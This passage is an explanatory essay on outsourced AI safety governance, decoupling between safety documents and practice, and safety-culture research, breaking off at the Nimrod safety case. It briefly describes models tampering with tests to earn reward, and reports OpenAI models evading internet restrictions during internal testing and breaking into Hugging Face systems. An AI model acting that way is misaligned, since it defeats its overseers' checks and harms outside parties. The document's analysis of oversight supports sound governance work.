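# Outsourced AI governance and the gap between safety documents and engineering practice

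## What is outsourced AI governance, and which engineering decisions should it reach?

Outsourced AI governance means that people outside an AI developer's staff design or run some of its safety rules, reviews, audits or tests. These developers are mainly the companies behind the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some bring in outsiders for skills they lack, such as a virologist who can judge whether a model's advice would help someone grow a pathogen. Others want outside support for claims that customers, insurers or regulators would be unlikely to believe from the company alone. Public promises are another reason. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic counted itself among the companies that had pledged in a White House accord to work with external auditors or evaluators.

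Most of this outside work begins or ends in a document, while engineers do the work that creates the risk. "Engineers" here includes the researchers who make decisions about data, training, testing and release.

### The documents

The central document is usually a safety framework, in which a developer publishes which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches given thresholds. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the usual process. An internal team first tests whether a model crosses a capability threshold, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon. If it does, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

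A system card accompanies a particular model and reports its test results and known risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) compares it to a company's financial statements, which management prepares and someone independent should check. A risk report covers the developer's wider position. Anthropic issues one every three to six months, with threat models, evidence, safeguards and reviews of past decisions, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

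The best-known AI governance certificate is based on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, so it covers management procedures and provides little information about any one model. The security consultancy RockCyber warns buyers not to accept the standard's name as evidence in itself. The same caution applies to the documentation reviewers read, which the Frontier Model Forum concedes shows "intended designs rather than operational implementations".

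### The outsiders

| Outsider | Who usually pays | What it sees | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy consultant | The developer, or donors if the adviser is a nonprofit | Existing policies, conversations with managers | A draft framework or procedure |
| Certification body | The company that wants the certificate | Management procedures and a sample of records | A certificate against a standard |
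| Auditor | The audited company | Records, staff and systems, as far as the contract allows | A report on whether claims are true and practice meets a standard |
| Compliance-software vendor | The subscribing company | Whatever staff enter or connect | Registers, checklists, dashboards |
| Model evaluator | The developer, donors or a government | A model, usually through its ordinary interface | Test results, often a paragraph in a system card |
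| Outside adviser to the board | The developer | Briefings and reports from management | Advice, sometimes a power to approve or to request a review |

These trades have few settled rules. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, the Center for Democracy and Technology's September 2026 survey of proposals, covers options including audits, private bodies that certify models, a single testing organisation, government approval before release, and assessors inside the companies. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* starts with a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and leaves professional certification for practitioners until later. Compliance software has a longer history. The *AI Governance Vendor Report* (2026) from IAPP, the privacy profession's main association, dates the first vendors to about 2010 and ties recent demand to organisations adopting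 AI. These vendors are therefore probably the least important outsiders at a company that builds frontier models.

Companies usually pay the assessors who evaluate them. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers all its outside assessors payment or free model use, though some decline. Payment does not depend on the results. OpenAI's published contract excerpts call the assessor "Supplier" and require OpenAI's written approval before the assessor publishes, which OpenAI describes as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than a hundred researchers and practitioners asked for stricter terms, including that assessors have full editorial control and no other significant business with the company.

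The worry about an auditor's other business with the company it audits comes from accounting. Brundage and colleagues recount that Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting, so the firm was checking work it had helped to design. The roles overlap in AI as well. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, offers developers help with their frameworks and posts drafts it calls illustrative in *Published company policies*, and it also reviews developers' risk reports. Accenture, a consultancy that helps businesses deploy AI, became one of Anthropic's evaluators in September 2026. Anthropic admits in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

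Access varies even more than pay. At the generous end, OpenAI has given some evaluators early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards, and the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers. A survey by Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, most evaluators could only send a model questions and read its replies. It also found that outsiders concentrated on what models could do and gave comparatively little attention to how companies managed risk. Brundage and colleagues knew of no established precedent for an outside assessment of a frontier developer's risk culture or internal processes.

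More documents would not necessarily fill that gap. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Jacek Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. He said auditors need access to people above all.

Boards can hire an outside firm for internal audit, which is one of the sourcing options in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025). Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who choose some of its directors. Since April 2026, the trust has had the power to request outside review of risk reports and to approve the company's choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's list of policy changes. Even so, most of what the trustees know still comes from management's briefings.

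### The decisions

A large model takes months to build, and the decisions that shape its risks are made at very different points in that process. Developers publish little about who makes which decisions, so any account of how they are divided is a rough pattern with exceptions.

First, a team of researchers chooses the text, code and images the model will train on, and decides whether to remove material such as laboratory protocols for dangerous viruses. The head of that team normally makes the final decision, weighing each exclusion against how much it would reduce the model's general ability.

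The next engineering decisions are about training objectives. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a program scores the attempts. Researchers build "environments" for this, each consisting of a task, the tools the model may use, and a scoring rule. An environment that rewards code for passing its tests also rewards a model that finds a way to tamper with the tests. One researcher may write such a rule in an afternoon, and quite possibly no executive will ever read it. *Send them in*, by the policy writer Anton Leicht, traces many of the gravest risks to decisions about how to set up a training run or an environment.

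Training produces checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model. The evaluation team and the people who run the training decide together which checkpoints to test for dangerous capabilities, since a full round of tests takes staff time and computing power. Safety leads draft the thresholds for these capabilities, and executives approve them. But whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on how many attempts the testers allow, which tools they give it and how hard they try to draw the ability out, and evaluation engineers decide much of this.

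Well-informed people can still disagree about the result. The reviewers behind METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data. They agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July 15 models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed their early-warning threshold.

A company's own staff use a model long before the public sees it, often as an agent that carries out long tasks by itself with access to internal code and servers. Research and infrastructure leads usually grant those permissions. One of the worst incidents of 2026 began during this internal use. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI models, during internal testing, got around restrictions on internet access and broke into the production systems of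 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Senior executives make the release decision, with a recommendation from the safety team and a launch date that other departments have planned around. When something goes wrong afterwards, on-call engineers and the security team make the first decisions, such as whether to cut off access or go back to an older model. Managers then decide what to disclose.

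A pre-release review comes near the end of this process. Brundage and colleagues report that at the turn of 2026 outsiders rarely got access more than a few weeks before launch. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models, says in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint. By then the data and the environments have been fixed for months, and staff may have been using the model for weeks. A reviewer who finds a problem can still delay the launch or prompt an extra filter, but it is harder to get a different training run. Some reviews come even later. METR, for example, published its verdict on the July 15 models on November 5.

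Outsiders can change engineering work when a company invites them early enough. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, its researchers trained a copy towards misuse to estimate the worst case, and outside assessors examined the method over several weeks. OpenAI says it changed the procedure in response, and it published its reasons for rejecting the other recommendations. The assessors thus influenced how OpenAI tested the model, but not how it built it. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with some of an employee's access, could in principle influence those earlier decisions too.

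### One commitment, from the page to the task list

Suppose a developer's framework contains the sentence "no release before dangerous-capability tests are complete". The sentence is invented, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists testing before deployment as a shared feature of such policies.

A commitment to test models for dangerous capabilities before release affects engineers' work only after several people have acted on it. A policy manager has to decide what counts as release, which capabilities are dangerous and when a test is complete. A safety lead turns those definitions into a list of tests with pass marks and puts a named person in charge. That person files tasks in the tracking system engineers use for their other work, such as running the biology and hacking tests on the release candidate, with ten attempts per question and results due to the launch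 reviewer by Thursday. An engineer then runs the tests. The launch procedure also needs a gate that stops the release until the results are in or a named person waives the requirement. For example, the release software might block publication of any model that has no signed test result attached.

Safety documents can fail to guide engineering because of their wording. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of twelve developers, found commitments so vague that it was difficult to tell whether companies had kept them. On outside testing, Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's "as appropriate" and OpenAI's "when available and feasible". A company can hardly break a commitment qualified in this way, and its engineers can't schedule work from it.

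The wording of safety policies also changes. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, included a commitment to pause development if adequate safeguards were not ready in time, and the company substantially rewrote the document in February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. By July the policy was at version 3.4 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). Some of the changes in between were minor, but a task list written in March still reflects the March text, so someone has to be responsible for checking it against the current version.

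The sentence may also never become a task. A consultant drafts the framework and leaves, policy staff maintain the document, engineers maintain the tracker, and each group assumes the other is following up.

Even if the tests run, the version that ships can differ from the version that passed, because developers often keep training after they give testers a checkpoint. Brundage and colleagues list model updates during an evaluation, which invalidate earlier results, among the practical obstacles that evaluators face.

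Evaluations can also run late. Anthropic disclosed that it finished some evaluations three days late in the first year of its policy, according to the website AI Productivity. The delay was small, and the disclosure suggests that somebody was checking dates against the policy. It would be a worse sign if a company launched on schedule, finished its tests the following week, and recorded neither fact. A requirement to finish tests before launch offers little protection if the person who can waive it is also responsible for the launch date.

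Finally, even if everyone does their part, the risk can come from something the sentence doesn't cover. It covers release but not internal use. A model could run inside the company for months with broad permissions and break out as OpenAI's models did, and the developer would still be in full compliance.

Organisational sociologists use the term "policy–practice decoupling" when an organisation adopts a policy that its staff do not carry out in their daily work. They use "means–ends decoupling" when staff do carry out the policy but it fails to achieve its purpose, as with internal use.

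An outsider who read only the framework would find the same sentence in each of these cases. Closer access would help, but Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that even evaluators inside the company may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. The questions are therefore whether outside programmes reach decisions about data, training, testing, internal use, release and incidents, or only the documents, and how anyone could tell.

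## Why do organisations adopt rules that their daily work does not follow?

Sociologists first answered this question by studying American schools. In the 1970s, school districts had formal standards that seemed to meet the demands of government and the local community, while teachers and administrators largely kept to their old routines. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), Meyer and Rowan generalised this observation into a theory of organisations. Most later research on decoupling, the gap between formal rules and daily work, starts from that theory.

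Meyer and Rowan were arguing against the older view that organisations set up departments, policies and procedures because complex work needs coordinating. They accepted that this explains some formal structure. But researchers kept finding organisations that went on adding rules even though their staff often broke them and did not carry out decisions, so the rules had to serve some purpose besides coordination.

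### Rules as myths

Meyer and Rowan called the rules "myths", meaning beliefs that a procedure is the proper, rational way to reach a goal, held so widely that people stop asking whether it works. They did not mean that the rules are false. Their examples include personnel departments, safety departments and economic forecasts. A company puts up No Smoking signs partly because a building without them looks negligent, whether or not anybody enforces the rule.

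Organisations benefit from adopting the procedures that outsiders expect. Banks lend more readily to an organisation that looks well run, donors give to it, and insurers and courts treat it more leniently. After a failure, managers can also point to the procedures to show investors that they acted prudently. None of these benefits depends on whether the procedures improve the work. A firm with an excellent safety record could still have trouble justifying its lack of a safety department.

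Staff run into trouble when they apply a general rule to particular cases. A standard medical treatment, for example, may make little sense for a given patient. Following the rule also takes time and money, and rules from different sources can contradict each other. An organisation could refuse the rule, but it would then lose the support that came with adopting it. If its leaders admitted that the rule doesn't fit, the effect would be much the same. They could promise reform, but that would concede that the present arrangement is not valid.

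According to Meyer and Rowan, organisations tend to keep the rule and let daily work depart from it. Managers hand the work to professionals and don't watch closely. They state goals vaguely, or in terms of activity: "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients." They neglect data on results. Colleagues sort out practical problems among themselves, often in ways the rules forbid.

A serious inspection would expose the gap between the rules and the daily work, so organisations keep inspections rare or turn them into a ritual. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, trustees and government departments usually cooperate by accepting credentials and vague goals at face value, because checking would be expensive and would insult people they have to deal with. Meyer and Rowan called this the "logic of confidence", in which people assume that everyone else is doing their job in good faith. A board member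 who sees an AI governance certificate and doesn't ask which records the certifier sampled is making the same assumption.

Meyer and Rowan expected rules and daily work to diverge mainly where outsiders cannot easily inspect the output. Customers can inspect a car and reject it, so a car maker has to keep its procedures close to what happens on the production line. Nobody can inspect a high-school graduate in the same way. Meyer and Rowan considered research and development units closer to schools than to factories, because their methods are uncertain and their output is hard to appraise. An AI developer seems to resemble both. Its customers find out within days whether a model writes good code, but they have almost no way to tell whether it would help someone grow a pathogen. By this reasoning, a company could follow its product engineering procedures closely and its safety procedures loosely,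 even if the staff in both areas were equally good.

Tolbert and Zucker (1994), in *Institutional Analyses of Organizations*, found a contradiction in the theory. If people take a rule for granted, it ought to shape what they do. If they privately think it is for show, they don't take it for granted, and "myth" is the wrong word. A simpler explanation may then be enough: organisations show the people who control their money what those people want to see. The objection is a good one, and it matters in practice. Engineers who believe in a safety framework but have never received a task from it might welcome one more readily than engineers who think the framework was written for journalists.

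### How the same document turns up everywhere

Meyer and Rowan explained why one organisation adopts a rule, and DiMaggio and Powell (2000), in *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, asked why whole industries adopt the same ones. They argued that managers who rationally try to change their own organisations paradoxically make them all more alike. They described three pressures. Coercive pressure comes from those an organisation depends on, such as governments and funders. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to copy others when nobody knows what works. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members share a training and bring its habits to each new employer.

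Organisations become alike faster when consultants advise them. DiMaggio and Powell watched consultants work at WNET, New York's public television station, after the Reagan administration cut its funding. As Harrison (2024) recounts in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, WNET consisted of many small, autonomous departments, and the consultants recommended a more top-down organisation that would make it seem modern. WNET ended up looking like any other broadcaster. DiMaggio and Powell compared consulting firms to Johnny Appleseed, the American folk hero who planted apple trees wherever he went, because the firms spread a few organisational models across the country.

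AI developers are under all three pressures. Governments and large customers ask for safety documents, no one is sure what a good one contains, and a fairly small group of specialists moves between the companies, the nonprofits that advise them and the bodies that evaluate them. Their frameworks are therefore likely to look alike, but this similarity is poor evidence about their engineering. Meyer and Rowan expected organisations in the same industry to resemble each other on paper and to differ a good deal in practice. A shared commitment to test before deployment therefore doesn't show how many of the companies delay a launch to do the testing.

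### What researchers found when they counted

Decoupling is hard to measure because a researcher has to observe both policy and practice in many organisations. For years, most of the evidence came from single cases. In 1991, Lauren Edelman and colleagues reported one at a small liberal arts college, where an affirmative action officer issued policy statements that met the legal requirements while keeping discretion over hiring and promotion.

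In *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, Edelman, a sociologist of law, traced when 52 organisations changed their personnel practices. She found that the civil-rights mandates of the 1960s had made arbitrary treatment of employees look illegitimate, and that formal protections for employees spread as a result. Her 1992 article, *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*, examined how employers responded to unclear law. The Civil Rights Act banned discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin but did not clearly define discrimination. According to the podcast Talking About Organizations, in *Organizations and Law*, this left employers to work out what compliance meant and how to measure it. They responded in many different ways, and the responses that spread were those that successfully showed an effort to comply.

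In a later book, *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) argued that judges came to defer to these symbolic compliance structures. If so, companies subject to a vague law can end up determining what it requires. The same could happen with AI safety frameworks. Developers wrote the first ones, so a legislator or judge who needs a definition of adequate care will find one already drafted by the companies it is meant to constrain.

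Edelman's work shows how symbolic policies spread better than it shows how often organisations fail to follow them. The best figures on that come from research on executive pay. In the 1970s and 1980s, shareholders pressed large American companies to tie their chief executives' pay to long-term performance, and many boards adopted incentive plans. In *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, Westphal and Zajac (1994) followed 570 of the largest corporations over two decades and found that many did not use the plans they had adopted. Across this and a later study, 54 percent of the plans led to no award of shares. Unused plans were more common where the chief executive was powerful and where the company had been performing badly. Early adopters were more likely to intend to use their plans, while late adopters seemed to want the legitimacy that came with having one.

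Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, used share buy-backs to measure more finely how far companies' practice departs from their policy. When a board announces a buy-back, it authorises the company to purchase a stated number of its own shares. Investors generally like these announcements, but the plan doesn't say when the company will buy, and it may buy few shares or none. The 412 firms in the study adopted 544 plans between September 1986 and December 1990, up from 148 in the previous five years. On average, a company bought 9 percent of the shares it could have bought under its plan each year, a pace that would leave the plan well under half complete after five years.

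They then asked which companies bought back the least stock. They scored each chief executive's power over the board on four measures: how long the chief executive had served compared with the directors, what share of the directors had been appointed since the chief executive took over, whether the chief executive also chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned. They also recorded which companies shared directors. Firms with powerful chief executives bought back less. So did firms whose directors sat on other boards that had left buy-backs or incentive plans unused, and firms that had themselves left an incentive plan unused in the past. Directors apparently learn on one board that a policy need not be carried out, and apply that lesson on other boards, even to different policies.

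The differences are modest. In the study's main estimates, having a chief executive one standard deviation more powerful than average was associated with buying about 0.4 percentage points fewer shares per year, compared with an average of 9%. A firm tied only to companies that had bought none of their planned shares bought about 2 percentage points less than a firm tied only to companies that had bought all of them. The study is also observational, and although Westphal and Zajac controlled for cash, debt, size and performance, a finance director can have decent reasons for holding back that don't appear in any database. The incentive plans are a clearer example, since it is hard to think of a good reason to adopt a pay plan and never pay anyone under it.

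Meyer and Rowan described decoupling as serving the organisation. Westphal and Zajac showed that it also serves particular people, who keep control over money or pay that the policy would have taken from them. At an AI developer, the comparable person would be the one whose launch is delayed if the safety commitment is enforced.

### Following the rule and missing the purpose

All these cases are examples of policy–practice decoupling. In 2012 Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell (who had also co-written the iron cage paper) argued that this was becoming harder to sustain, because auditors, lawyers and the public no longer took organisations at their word. They said that more organisations were therefore doing what their policies said, but that this led to more means–ends decoupling, in which an organisation follows a procedure that does little to achieve its goal.

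*Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* (Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen, 2024) describes a British development charity working in South-East Asia. Donors wanted evidence of good management, so the head office began to count beneficiaries. The Asia office took the count seriously. It dropped advocacy work, whose beneficiaries are hard to count, and replaced the small experimental projects it had been good at with repeats of old ones that added a few thousand people to the total. Improving health became a matter of counting toilets. Their number rose, but there was hardly any evidence that anyone was healthier. The charity's director for Asia said it was a success story "in the books" but a failure "for us".

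An inspector who checked only whether staff followed the policy would have passed that office. An AI evaluation team could be in the same position if it ran every test in its framework on time and had the results signed, but the tests no longer measured what the newest models could do.

Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, explained in *The Audit Society* (1997) why outside checking might lead organisations to adopt rules that their daily work does not follow. An auditor usually can't judge directly whether a hospital heals people or a school teaches them, but can check whether there is a procedure for reviewing quality and whether someone signed the forms. An organisation that expects an audit therefore produces procedures and forms, which make it easier to audit. The audit may never test whether they also make it better at its work. Power's critics could fairly reply that some forms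 do make people stop and check. His argument is strongest where results are hard to observe, as they are in much of AI safety.

The charity's UK director, who had introduced the count, told Ramoglou and colleagues in an interview that he had never meant it to guide the work. He wanted a number that would give supporters a sense of scale, and he was frustrated that some staff had come to think it was the most important thing. Several managers in Asia had found it hard to believe that anyone expected them to take so limited a measure seriously. From this, Ramoglou and colleagues develop the idea of an "institutional game", in which policymakers sometimes promote a practice while silently expecting others to adopt it only for show. The policymakers can't say so because they would lose face with the people who believe in the practice. Staff who share their background understand what is expected,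 but staff in another country or new to the trade may not.

The evidence for this is thin, resting largely on one organisation and on a director who explained, after things had gone wrong, that he had meant something else. Ramoglou and colleagues confine the argument to auditing and accounting measures, and exclude practices that express an ethical commitment, such as respect for human rights or the environment. They recommend that policymakers tell organisations openly which measures to treat as ceremony. Few people would want that advice applied to a test of whether an AI model helps with biological weapons. Still, their basic point applies to AI safety. A company told "you must have a safety framework" can't tell from those words whether the official or customer wants it to change a training run or just to file a document. It learns which from what happens to companies that produce only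 the document.

### The economic rival

An economist can explain much of this without myths. Suppose a company has already published a safety commitment and is deciding whether to carry it out. It gets the credit for publishing either way, so that benefit drops out of the comparison. If it stops at the document, it saves the cost of the work and risks a penalty if someone finds out. If it does the work, it pays the cost and gets whatever the work is worth to the company itself, such as fewer embarrassing failures. It does better by stopping at the document when

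*C* > *p* × *F* + *b*

where *C* is the cost saved, *p* the probability of detection, *F* the penalty on detection (including lost customers and reputation), and *b* the company's own benefit from real implementation.

In an invented example, the work would cost a company 9, the penalty for being caught without doing it is 50, and the work brings the company no other benefit. Stopping at the document is then cheaper on average whenever the chance of detection, *p*, is below 9/50, or 18 percent. If the work were worth 4 to the company, the threshold would fall to (9 − 4)/50, or 10 percent. If it were worth more than 9, the company would do the work even without inspections.

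Even an 18 percent chance of detection can be hard to reach, because detection takes several steps. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an outsider has a 60 percent chance of examining the right part of the process, a 50 percent chance of then noticing the gap, and a 50 percent chance of getting the finding to someone who can impose the penalty. The combined chance is 15 percent, which is below 18, so the company writes the document and leaves its practice unchanged. A contract that lets the company withhold a report lowers the last of these chances, however good the auditor is.

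*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) gives a fuller model of the same idea for AI. A vendor sells an AI system to a business customer. The vendor chooses how much to reduce the system's risks and how easy the system will be to audit. The customer then decides how closely to monitor it. A vendor who falls below the customer's minimum standard of auditability makes no sale.

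In the model, the vendor meets that minimum and goes no further, because extra openness would cost money and give a regulator more evidence to use against it. The vendor reduces risk only as far as the expected penalties justify. A customer that has built its business around the system and can't easily leave has little reason to monitor, because it couldn't do much with what it found. When it monitors less, the vendor faces less exposure and does less about the risk. Burnat and Davidson call the result "proxy compliance".

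Burnat and Davidson's worked example starts with a 60 percent chance of harm if the vendor does nothing. With a locked-in customer and no independent audit, the vendor's efforts reduce it to 37 percent. Making it easier to switch vendors reduces it to 27 percent. Also adding strong independent audit rights reduces it to zero, and in this model strong enough audit rights would do this even if the customer were still locked in. The zero deserves little weight because they chose the numbers for illustration, and the model has a single vendor, no reputation built up over time, and an assumption that enough effort removes the harm entirely. They also note that an audit can become a ceremony that adds little to the vendor's exposure.

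The model does explain why visible compliance can stay the same while real compliance shrinks. The vendor always meets the minimum, so a buyer comparing documents would see no difference between the 37 percent case and the 27 percent case. The outlook for catastrophic risks is probably worse than the example suggests. Customers in the model monitor because some of the harm would fall on them, whereas most victims of a pandemic would not be the developer's customers.

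### Where the explanations disagree

Both accounts predict plenty of documents and less practice, so finding a gap doesn't show which account explains it. They differ in what they predict will happen next.

If companies weigh the cost of compliance against the penalties, more frequent and thorough inspections should increase implementation once detection becomes likely enough. Under Meyer and Rowan's theory, organisations would try to turn the new inspections into a ritual, and the inspectors, who have their own relationships to protect, might let them. Bromley and Powell would expect staff to do more of what the inspectors check, without necessarily improving the result. It therefore matters whether a study of stricter auditing measures outcomes or only conformity, a difficulty that also affects research on certified firms in other industries.

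If a rule is cheap to follow and plainly useful to the company, the inequality predicts that the company will follow it unprompted. The sociologists would be less surprised to find it ignored, because nobody may ever have compared the document with the work. In that case, a larger fine does little until someone inside the company notices that there is a choice about whether to comply. Assigning one engineer to match the commitments to tasks might do more and would cost less.

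The accounts also differ on how the audience reacts. In the simplest economic version, investors who know that companies often adopt documents without acting on them should give those documents less weight. Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, tested this on more than 400 corporations over ten years. Share prices rose when companies adopted incentive plans, even plans they did not go on to use, and adopting a plan for show also made other, more substantial reforms less likely. An economist could partly explain the price rise, because investors can't know on the day of the announcement which plans will go unused, and it is reasonable to pay something for the average plan. But the favourable reaction could last even when companies did not carry out their plans. Westphal and Zajac later suggested that this was because an investor who suspects a plan is empty still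 has to guess whether other investors suspect it too, and the market had responded well to past announcements. They added that the finance research of the time had not considered that companies might leave share buy-backs unfinished, so few people were checking whether companies completed them.

The finding about powerful chief executives fits either account, provided that the economic one separates executives' interests from the company's. An executive may keep a bonus or a launch date because the company saves the cost of following its rules, while any penalty falls on shareholders or a successor. Adopting rules without following them is therefore worthwhile for that executive much more often than for the company.

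Some decoupling of formal rules from daily work is surely deceitful, but the sociological account doesn't require deceit. Meyer and Rowan wrote that the confidence ceremony creates is "in no way fraudulent", because people who believe in their organisation often work hard behind the scenes to make things come out right. A safety lead at an AI company and its engineers may each believe that the other is following up, and an investigator who interviewed them looking for a liar would find no cause for concern. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether loosely run organisations do better or worse in the long run. Ceremonial policies do sometimes come to govern the work later, which is called recoupling.

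## What do accident investigations and safety-culture research say about safety documents?

Serious accidents let outsiders compare safety documents with daily work in unusual detail. Investigators can demand internal records and question the people who signed them, whereas Westphal and Zajac had to infer boards' intentions from how many shares their companies bought. But investigators study only organisations that have had a serious accident, and they know the outcome when they do. Safety researchers have tried to avoid both problems by measuring how organisations treat safety before anything goes wrong.

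### Safety culture and safety climate

The term "safety culture" comes from nuclear power. Expert advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced it in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl reactor accident, according to the foreword of the agency's *Safety Culture* (1991). Their definition, which Sophia's *What is safety culture* reproduces, covers the attitudes and characteristics of organisations and individuals that make nuclear safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance".

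Sometimes the problem with safety documents is that they don't exist. Aerossurance's *Chernobyl* summarises a later assessment of that accident, which is often remembered as a case of operators breaking the rules. The assessment found that the operators had put the reactor into a condition that virtually guaranteed an accident, but had not violated several vital operating policies, because nobody had written those policies. Nor had anyone told them how dangerous this type of reactor was at low power.

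Safety culture has no settled definition. *What is safety culture?*, from Britain's rail safety body RSSB, lists definitions ranging from "the way we do things around here" to "a safety ethic". A term this broad is easy to apply after an accident. An investigator can find that managers cut corners, conclude that the culture was poor, and then cite the poor culture as the reason they cut corners. This explanation is circular unless someone could have detected the poor culture beforehand. *Developing safety cooperation* reports a separate complaint that managers use the idea to promote their own values as the "right" culture.

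Safety climate is a narrower concept that is easier to measure: employees' shared perceptions of how their employer treats safety. The Israeli researcher Dov Zohar introduced it in 1980. *A Model for Promoting Occupational Safety and Health in Taiwan's Hospitals* says his questionnaire covered matters such as managers' attitudes, the safety officer's status, the effect of the required pace of work, and whether working safely helped or harmed promotion chances.

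In a typical survey, employees rate how much they agree with statements such as "my manager would accept a delay to fix a safety problem" (an invented example). Researchers average the answers for each team or site. They check that colleagues' answers are broadly similar, since a safety climate is supposed to be shared, and then compare the scores with injury records.

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, find a moderate relationship between safety climate and injuries. In 2009, Michael Christian and colleagues reported a correlation of −0.39 between a work group's safety climate and its accidents and injuries, where 0 would mean no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. For individual workers' perceptions of safety climate, the correlation was only −0.14. At −0.39, roughly 63 percent of work groups with a better-than-median climate would have fewer injuries than the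 median group, compared with 50 percent if climate and injuries were unrelated.

Injuries also affect safety-climate scores. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Jeremy Beus and colleagues found that an organisation's safety climate predicted later injuries with a correlation of −0.24, while injuries predicted later climate slightly more strongly, at −0.29. Workers who have seen colleagues get hurt apparently conclude that their employer doesn't take safety very seriously. Of the topics climate surveys cover, management's commitment to safety was the most dependable predictor of injuries.

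More recent studies have not settled the question of cause. *Enhancing hospital safety* found a much stronger link between climate and safety performance, with a coefficient of 0.62, but says better methods are needed to establish causality. Performance here means behaviour such as complying with safety rules, rather than avoiding injuries. *Examining the effect of safety climate on accident risk through job stress* cites research by Probst and colleagues that linked poorer climates to under-reporting of accidents. A site with a poor climate can therefore look safer in its injury records than it is, which would make climate seem to matter less than it does.

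Most workplace injuries are small events, such as falls and burns, and are poor evidence of the risk of rare catastrophes. When the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded on the evening of 20 April 2010, managers from BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, were aboard, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work. A safety-climate survey might still help diagnose problems at an AI company, but nobody could check its scores against an injury log, because most of the people harmed would be outside the company.

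### Work that is about safety

In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) use "safety work" to mean whatever an organisation does mainly to manage safety, such as holding safety meetings or writing risk assessments. The "safety of work" is the prevention of injury. They argue that safety work is primarily a performance, which may prevent injuries but also has other purposes.

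The blog post *Smoke screen safety* criticizes a scheme that divides safety work into four kinds. Social safety work affirms that people value safety, demonstrated safety work proves it to outsiders, administrative safety work sets and follows rules, and physical safety work changes the working environment. At an AI developer, a chief executive's speech about safety would be social, a system card demonstrated, and a sign-off form administrative. Taking away an agent's access to production servers would be physical, and is the only one of these examples that directly changes the hazard. The blog post objects that safety is none of these things and is about helping people to tackle risk. That objection is too sweeping, but some useful work does fit the scheme badly, such as a conversation in which a safety lead persuades a researcher to rewrite a scoring rule.

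In *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) observed how safety staff spend their time. The staff concentrated on social, demonstrated and administrative work, and found it organisationally hard to change physical conditions. They often couldn't say what a task was meant to achieve. When their advice conflicted with line managers' objectives, the objectives took priority. An ethnography can't show how common these patterns are.

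Some documents are useful to an organisation mainly because they let work begin. *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2022), a theoretical paper, gives the example of a document that gets a project past a contractual requirement. If a builder has to hand in a safety plan before entering a site, the plan has served its purpose for the builder once they are allowed in, and nobody needs to read it again.

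The American sociologist Lee Clarke described a more extreme case in *Mission Improbable* (1999), which examined plans for reactor meltdowns, huge oil spills and nuclear attacks. He called them "fantasy documents", because they had no chance of working but reassured the public and the organisations themselves that somebody was in control. In Meyer and Rowan's theory, an organisation could usually follow its rules if it were willing to accept the drawbacks. Clarke's planners couldn't follow theirs, because nobody knew how to do what the plans promised. His claim is hard to test, since most such plans are never used. An exception was the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, when such a plan was put to use.

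### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had reached a hot-air pipe in the lower fuselage, a hazard that engineers understand quite well. The aircraft already had a safety case, completed by 2005, that was meant to find and deal with potentially catastrophic hazards.

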